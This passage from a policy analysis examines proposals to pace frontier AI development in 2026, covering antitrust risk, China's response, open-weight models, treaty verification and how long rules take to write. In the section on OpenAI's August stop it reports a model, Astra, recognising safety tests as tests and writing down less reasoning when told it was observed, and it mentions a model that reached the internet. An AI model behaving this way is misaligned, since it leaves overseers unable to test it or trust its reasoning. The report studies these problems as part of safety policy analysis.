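| Each company decides alone to slow down | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share security flaws, incident reports and defences | Low; US authorities accepted similar sharing about cyberattacks in 2014 |
| Companies agree on common test methods | Moderate; usually judged under the rule of reason, but a test could unfairly keep out a rival |
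| Each company hires the same auditor, who can trigger a pause for all of them | Higher, since one company's failed test would limit another's output |
| Companies agree directly to limit the pace of development | Highest; a court might condemn the agreement without hearing the safety argument |

Common test methods can also slow a company down if its model fails. But companies would still compete to pass, whereas a joint speed limit would restrict even a company whose models passed every test. The distinction is less clear when competitors also set the pass mark. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market.

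The features that would make a pause credible would also increase companies' antitrust risk. Companies would have to make commitments, notify each other, accept checks and face consequences for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Good intentions might not be an adequate defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

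Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the waiver was meant to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, which his company had already been doing with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He may well have been right about safety talks, but that does not settle whether the companies could agree on a pace of development.

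Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption. The Justice Department was more open. Its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said officials were considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any leading developer with a concern could meet with them. None had requested a meeting by mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

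About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies' public support for the same idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak case could make companies more cautious.

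Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would be quicker than a law and easier to revise. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement decisions. Courts may find it persuasive, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue.

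Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal requirement to stop are not conspiring. The speed limit in Amodei's November outline would work this way and, if Congress passed it, would remove most of the need for a waiver.

### China's response and its own rules

Amodei wrote that pacing the world's AI development would require China's cooperation, and that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

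Asked about the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Global Times also accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted by Alberto. Both Guo and the newspaper were responding mainly to Amodei's proposals about China, so their comments don't show that Beijing would refuse a limit that applied equally to both countries.

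Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argues in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose. That approach would probably make talks easier, but the plan's chip controls would remain an obstacle.

Chinese officials take some AI risks seriously. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that the minister of state security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. His concerns included hostile forces using AI to threaten China's political system, whereas Amodei worries about models that escape control.

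China has stricter release rules than the United States in some respects. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, though the assessment concentrates on forbidden content. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, also covers the risk of losing control of AI, but companies don't have to follow it.

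In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments from an industry alliance. They promised to test their models, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The following July, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much as American companies' frameworks do.

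These documents could make it easier to agree on common tests. But they are voluntary, and some companies have been slow to follow through. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no safety framework for it.

China has its own proposals for international rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. NIPP (2026), an American think tank generally sceptical of arms control, sees the organisation as a challenge to the British and American institutes that test frontier models. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that China applies strict rules at home but is still reluctant to accept outside limits on development. Chinese companies might therefore adopt similar tests long before their government lets foreigners check the results.

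### Models that anyone can download

Many of the best Chinese models are open, and President Xi Jinping has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI. A release test works best when the developer keeps control of the model. Hassabis's standards body could stop companies from selling an untested Chinese model in the United States, but people could still download the weights from a foreign website and retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

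The waiting period has a similar gap, because a company that observes it can't stop a rival from building on an open model once the weights are public. If several companies slowed down but a developer of open models did not, that developer could catch up and give everyone else the same capabilities.

Testers could close part of this gap by examining an open model before its developer publishes the weights, and by judging it with the changes an attacker might make. This would work for Meta, which is subject to American law, but testing models from DeepSeek or Moonshot would require China's help. Governments could also regulate the cloud companies that run large open models for customers, since few people own enough computers to run the biggest ones themselves.

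Open release also weakens one reason to race. In the race model, the winner's advantage is smaller if the loser shares in the benefits, and a country that can download its rival's best AI system loses less by coming second. But open release would make dangerous models available to everyone, including people no treaty could bind.

### What treaties could count

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed tests underground, where a small explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States had wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so they settled for a ban that didn't require inspections.

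The SALT agreement of 1972, which Amodei cites as a model, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles because satellites could count them. The United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries added more. Companies could respond to a limit on computing power in the same way, by finding methods that get more out of each chip.

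Countries have also signed treaties that nobody could verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. A 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles did allow inspections, and under it American inspectors spent 13 years monitoring the gates of a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

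AI offers several things to count, some much easier to see than others:

| What to count | How outsiders could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records from the few companies that make them | Smuggled chips, and what owners use their chips for |
| Data centres | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Whether the computers are training a model or answering users' questions |
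| Training runs | Declarations, checked against records from the chips | Undeclared runs, and methods that need less computing power |
| How a company uses its models | Inspectors on site | Anything the company hides from them |

Chips are probably the closest equivalent to missile launchers, because a very large training run needs so many of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete 10^26 operations, and 1,000 chips would take almost eight years. A small hidden cluster therefore could not easily break a limit of 10^26 operations. But a country with a million declared chips could secretly use 1% of them and finish in less than ten months, so inspectors would also need to know what the country was using its declared chips for.

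Hardware built into the chips could help by recording how each chip is used or by blocking forbidden training runs. Each country would have to trust that the chips contained no back doors, which would be hard for China if an American company had designed them.

Measuring the pace of AI progress is much harder than counting chips. Sinha describes four levels in Amodei's plan for agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and Sinha objects that nobody has built a tool to measure that speed. A waiting period would be easier to define, but checking it would require inspectors inside the company, and no audit can yet rule out deliberate deception.

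War on the Rocks describes another problem with inspections, using an imaginary agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Each additional check could reveal valuable secrets, but protecting those secrets would leave more doubt about cheating. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations, but also work out what the host wanted to hide. Political opponents in either country could use any remaining doubt to demand more checks.

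NIPP rejects the comparison with arms control altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology that countries cannot count and cap like weapons. It also thinks China would gain by slowing everyone else down while China tried to catch up. The first objection is strongest against a limit on overall progress. Inspectors can at least estimate the size of the largest training runs, and limiting only those would leave most uses of AI alone.

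Two rival countries would need fewer inspections for an agreement that neither had much reason to break. For example, a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon would endanger both countries, so each would benefit from testing whether its own models could help make one, even if the other country did no testing.

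## Whether development has to stop while the rules are written

Even companies and countries that wanted the same rules would need time to write them, and AI would keep improving in the meantime. Whether that is a reason to stop depends largely on how fast AI improves compared with how fast the rules can be written, and on whether people could correct a bad rule before it did lasting harm.

### How long rules take

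The EU code of practice is a fairly fast example of rule-writing. The experts drafting it started at the end of September 2024 and had until 2 May 2025, but the European Commission published the code ten weeks late, on 10 July. They were working from a finished law, the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine the developers of general-purpose models.

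Europe's technical standards have taken longer. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by the end of April 2025. They missed that date, and in October 2025 they still hoped to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission then proposed postponing, by up to 16 months, the legal duties that relied on the standards. A standard for a few frontier developers would be much narrower, so it should take less time.

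American lawmakers have not been quick either. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California passed SB 53 in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The article argues that if light disclosure rules took that long, nobody should expect stricter ones in less than a year.

Researchers did stop some recombinant DNA experiments while they wrote the rules, a rare case that the Future of Life Institute cites as a precedent for a pause. Leading biologists called for a moratorium in July 1974 and agreed on interim rules at Asilomar seven months later. The US National Institutes of Health issued full guidelines in June 1976 and loosened them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The process took nearly two years, even though the biologists had a narrow set of experiments to regulate and little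 money at stake.

### How far AI could move in that time

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, gives models the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time a person needs.

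A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table shows how much it would grow during a lawmaking process of the same length that started today, if the trend held.

| Process | Time | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One quarterly revision of a test | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| The pause proposed in 2023 | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Drafting the EU code | 9 months | 5.7-fold |
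| The DNA guidelines, or Europe's technical standards as first scheduled | About 2 years | About 100-fold |
| From ChatGPT to SB 53 | 34 months | About 700-fold |

The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Growth at this rate would take them to about 86 hours, or two working weeks, in six months and to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, in two years.

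There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes an estimate for one model that ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that models completed 80% of the time, which grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

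The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by then. Even at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow elevenfold in two years.

### Fixed tests and revised tests

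A fixed test soon becomes too easy for new models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that researchers keep replacing benchmarks with harder ones and can't compare scores between the old and the new. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models scored about 20% on a test of reproducing research results in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

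METR's curve gives a rough idea of how fast this would happen to a regulator's test. In the 2025 paper, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. A fivefold rise in the horizon, which takes about eight months at the current rate, therefore raises a model's score on the same tasks from 50% to 80%. If the best model scored 50% on the day a regulator published a test, the best model available six months later would score about 73%, rising to 88% after a year and 98% after two.

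If the regulator replaced the test every quarter, the score would rise only from 50% to about 62% before each replacement. The regulator could then still use the test to tell which of two models was more capable, which it could not do if every model scored 98%.

Revising a test every quarter would get harder, though. To place a new task on METR's scale, someone has to be timed doing the task, and a person works about 520 hours in a quarter. If the trend held, the horizon would pass 520 hours in about 15 months. After that, nobody could finish a task at the limit of the best model's ability in time for the next revision. Regulators would have to rely on shorter tasks, estimates of how long the work would take, or AI systems to do the timing.

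A fixed test can stay useful if it checks for a dangerous capability instead of ranking models. Whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen matters as much in two years as it does today. A model that passes has the dangerous capability, but the result doesn't show how far the model exceeds the test's threshold, so regulators would still need to write the next test.

### The short stops of 2026

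In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its work over safety concerns, and Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a short waiting period. These measures show how developers use a pause and how much of that outsiders can see, although none was meant to give companies time to write shared rules.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | How the company used the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | Some reinforcement learning | Other training and the sale of existing models | Tightening security, testing, and starting to rewrite its safety framework |
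| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The sale of existing models | Dealing with the fault that had let a model reach the internet |
| Anthropic, at least six weeks from November | Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model | Other research, and releases of models it had already trained | Protecting its weights and improving alignment |
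| Anthropic, 14 days after training each new frontier model | Using that model to make future models more capable | Safety research with the new model, and capability research with older ones | Trying out a longer wait of the kind Amodei wants in law |

OpenAI's September stop had the clearest purpose, because the company knew what had gone wrong. By November, it had disconnected its frontier training from the live internet and built a system that could halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

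OpenAI's August stop over Astra's hacking ability was less conclusive. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), which appears to describe this stop, reports that Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers reported that they could not tell whether it was safe. More time is of limited use to testers when their methods no longer work.

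OpenAI's own statements are the main public evidence for both stops. It announced its agreements with embedded assessors in mid-November, after both had ended.

Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. It is also building restricted computing clusters, which should make its model designs harder to steal. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

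Only Anthropic can judge whether that progress is good enough, and outsiders never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by a software engineer, points out that the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in an October filing. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the engineer believes Anthropic did delay something.

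Anthropic might have had a gap in its pretraining schedule anyway. In the discussion below StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training. This is plausible, since The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably check whether the pause changed the schedule, if the company showed them its earlier plans.

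The 14-day wait is even harder for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not commit Anthropic to logging which jobs use a new model or to letting anyone inspect the log.

### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

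The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It simulates how researchers, AI systems and computing power produce better training methods, how much those methods improve the next AI system, and how much more of the research the new system can do. The forecasters run the simulation under many sets of assumptions, with and without a delay, and compare the dates at which AI reaches a given level. Delaying a training run makes little difference because researchers keep working during the delay, and the run can use what they find.

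Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival and still barely change when AI becomes dangerous.

A waiting period delays progress more because it slows the feedback loop itself. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model up to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the table combines their figures with Lifland's.

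| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he considers generous. Both sets of figures rely on the same model and could share its mistakes, so they don't confirm each other. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a much simpler calculation. If a model that nobody can stop is six generations away, and all progress stops for 14 days at each generation, the waits add up to 84 days.

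Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his 60-day wait would provide about four extra months, less than half the time it took to draft the EU code. The law could set a longer wait, as Lifland recommends, but lawmakers who want extra years would probably have to limit research as well as the use of new models.

### Releasing imperfect rules early

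Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argues against waiting for good rules at all. He wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a personal interest in how the company is regulated.

Karnofsky thinks it could easily take decades to manage the risks of AI as well as older industries manage theirs, because AI regulators lack comparable evidence. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core, and drug regulators can measure a medicine's effects in trials. AI regulators would need to know, for example, how much a future model could help a particular kind of terrorist make a particular weapon, but they have no such model to study and no record of past attacks.

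Some people would therefore delay AI until the rules are ready, while others would put off writing rules until the science is ready. Karnofsky finds both options unattractive and unrealistic if the wait could last decades. He suggests that companies develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version early, finding out what goes wrong and improving it. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with a safety framework that it called exploratory. He argues that critics should worry less about these documents' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the questions they list as open.

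Frequent revision does not guarantee better rules. Anthropic, for example, used a revision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Outsiders would have to check whether each revision strengthens or weakens the rules, as well as how many there are. Companies would also have to revise their frameworks often, because at METR's rate the time horizon of models grows tenfold between annual updates.

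### When one mistake is too many

Yudkowsky's objection to learning from accidents also applies here, because a bad rule could allow a mistake that nobody survives. Häggström compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. After reading Amodei's November proposals, he wrote that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure for the speed Amodei had in mind.

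Karnofsky's own reasoning partly supports this objection. He concedes that there may be no solid answers until AI systems clearly pose the risks, and that the danger may be serious by then. The first version of a rule would then be properly tested only when failure was already very harmful. Harms short of human extinction can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall stolen or published weights.

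Unlike the driver in Häggström's comparison, who can wait for the fog to lift, AI researchers could not find out where the danger begins just by halting development. They would still have to work it out, perhaps for decades. Lifland accepts this. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

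The objection is strongest against using trial and error on a system that might escape human control. It is much weaker against early rules on incident reports, because a badly chosen reporting deadline does little harm and a regulator can change it within weeks.

### What could start now

Several parts of a standard need no scientific breakthrough. Companies already know how to encrypt model weights and limit who can reach them, though building the defences takes time. Legislators have written incident-reporting rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access. Lifland supports making risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators compulsory.

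But a company can comply with such rules mainly on paper. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its actual policy.

A waiting period could also begin soon if lawmakers defined which models are new enough to trigger it and required companies to log how they use those models. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, though inspectors would then have to tell research from other uses.

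Other parts depend on research that nobody has finished. Testers need ways to examine a model that recognises tests, and to judge whether its written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Without these methods, a regulator can't reliably apply the rule that safety must keep up with capability. Lifland still thinks the government should have the power to block dangerous models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less. He expects the government's decisions to be contested.

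NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a system of checkpoints that Amodei has suggested. A developer whose model reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further. Development could continue under the rules that are ready now, and would stop only when a developer lacked the required evidence. But lawmakers would have to decide what happens at a checkpoint for which nobody has yet invented an adequate test. The checkpoint would have no effect if the developer could continue without one, and requiring the developer to wait would halt its work until researchers devised one.
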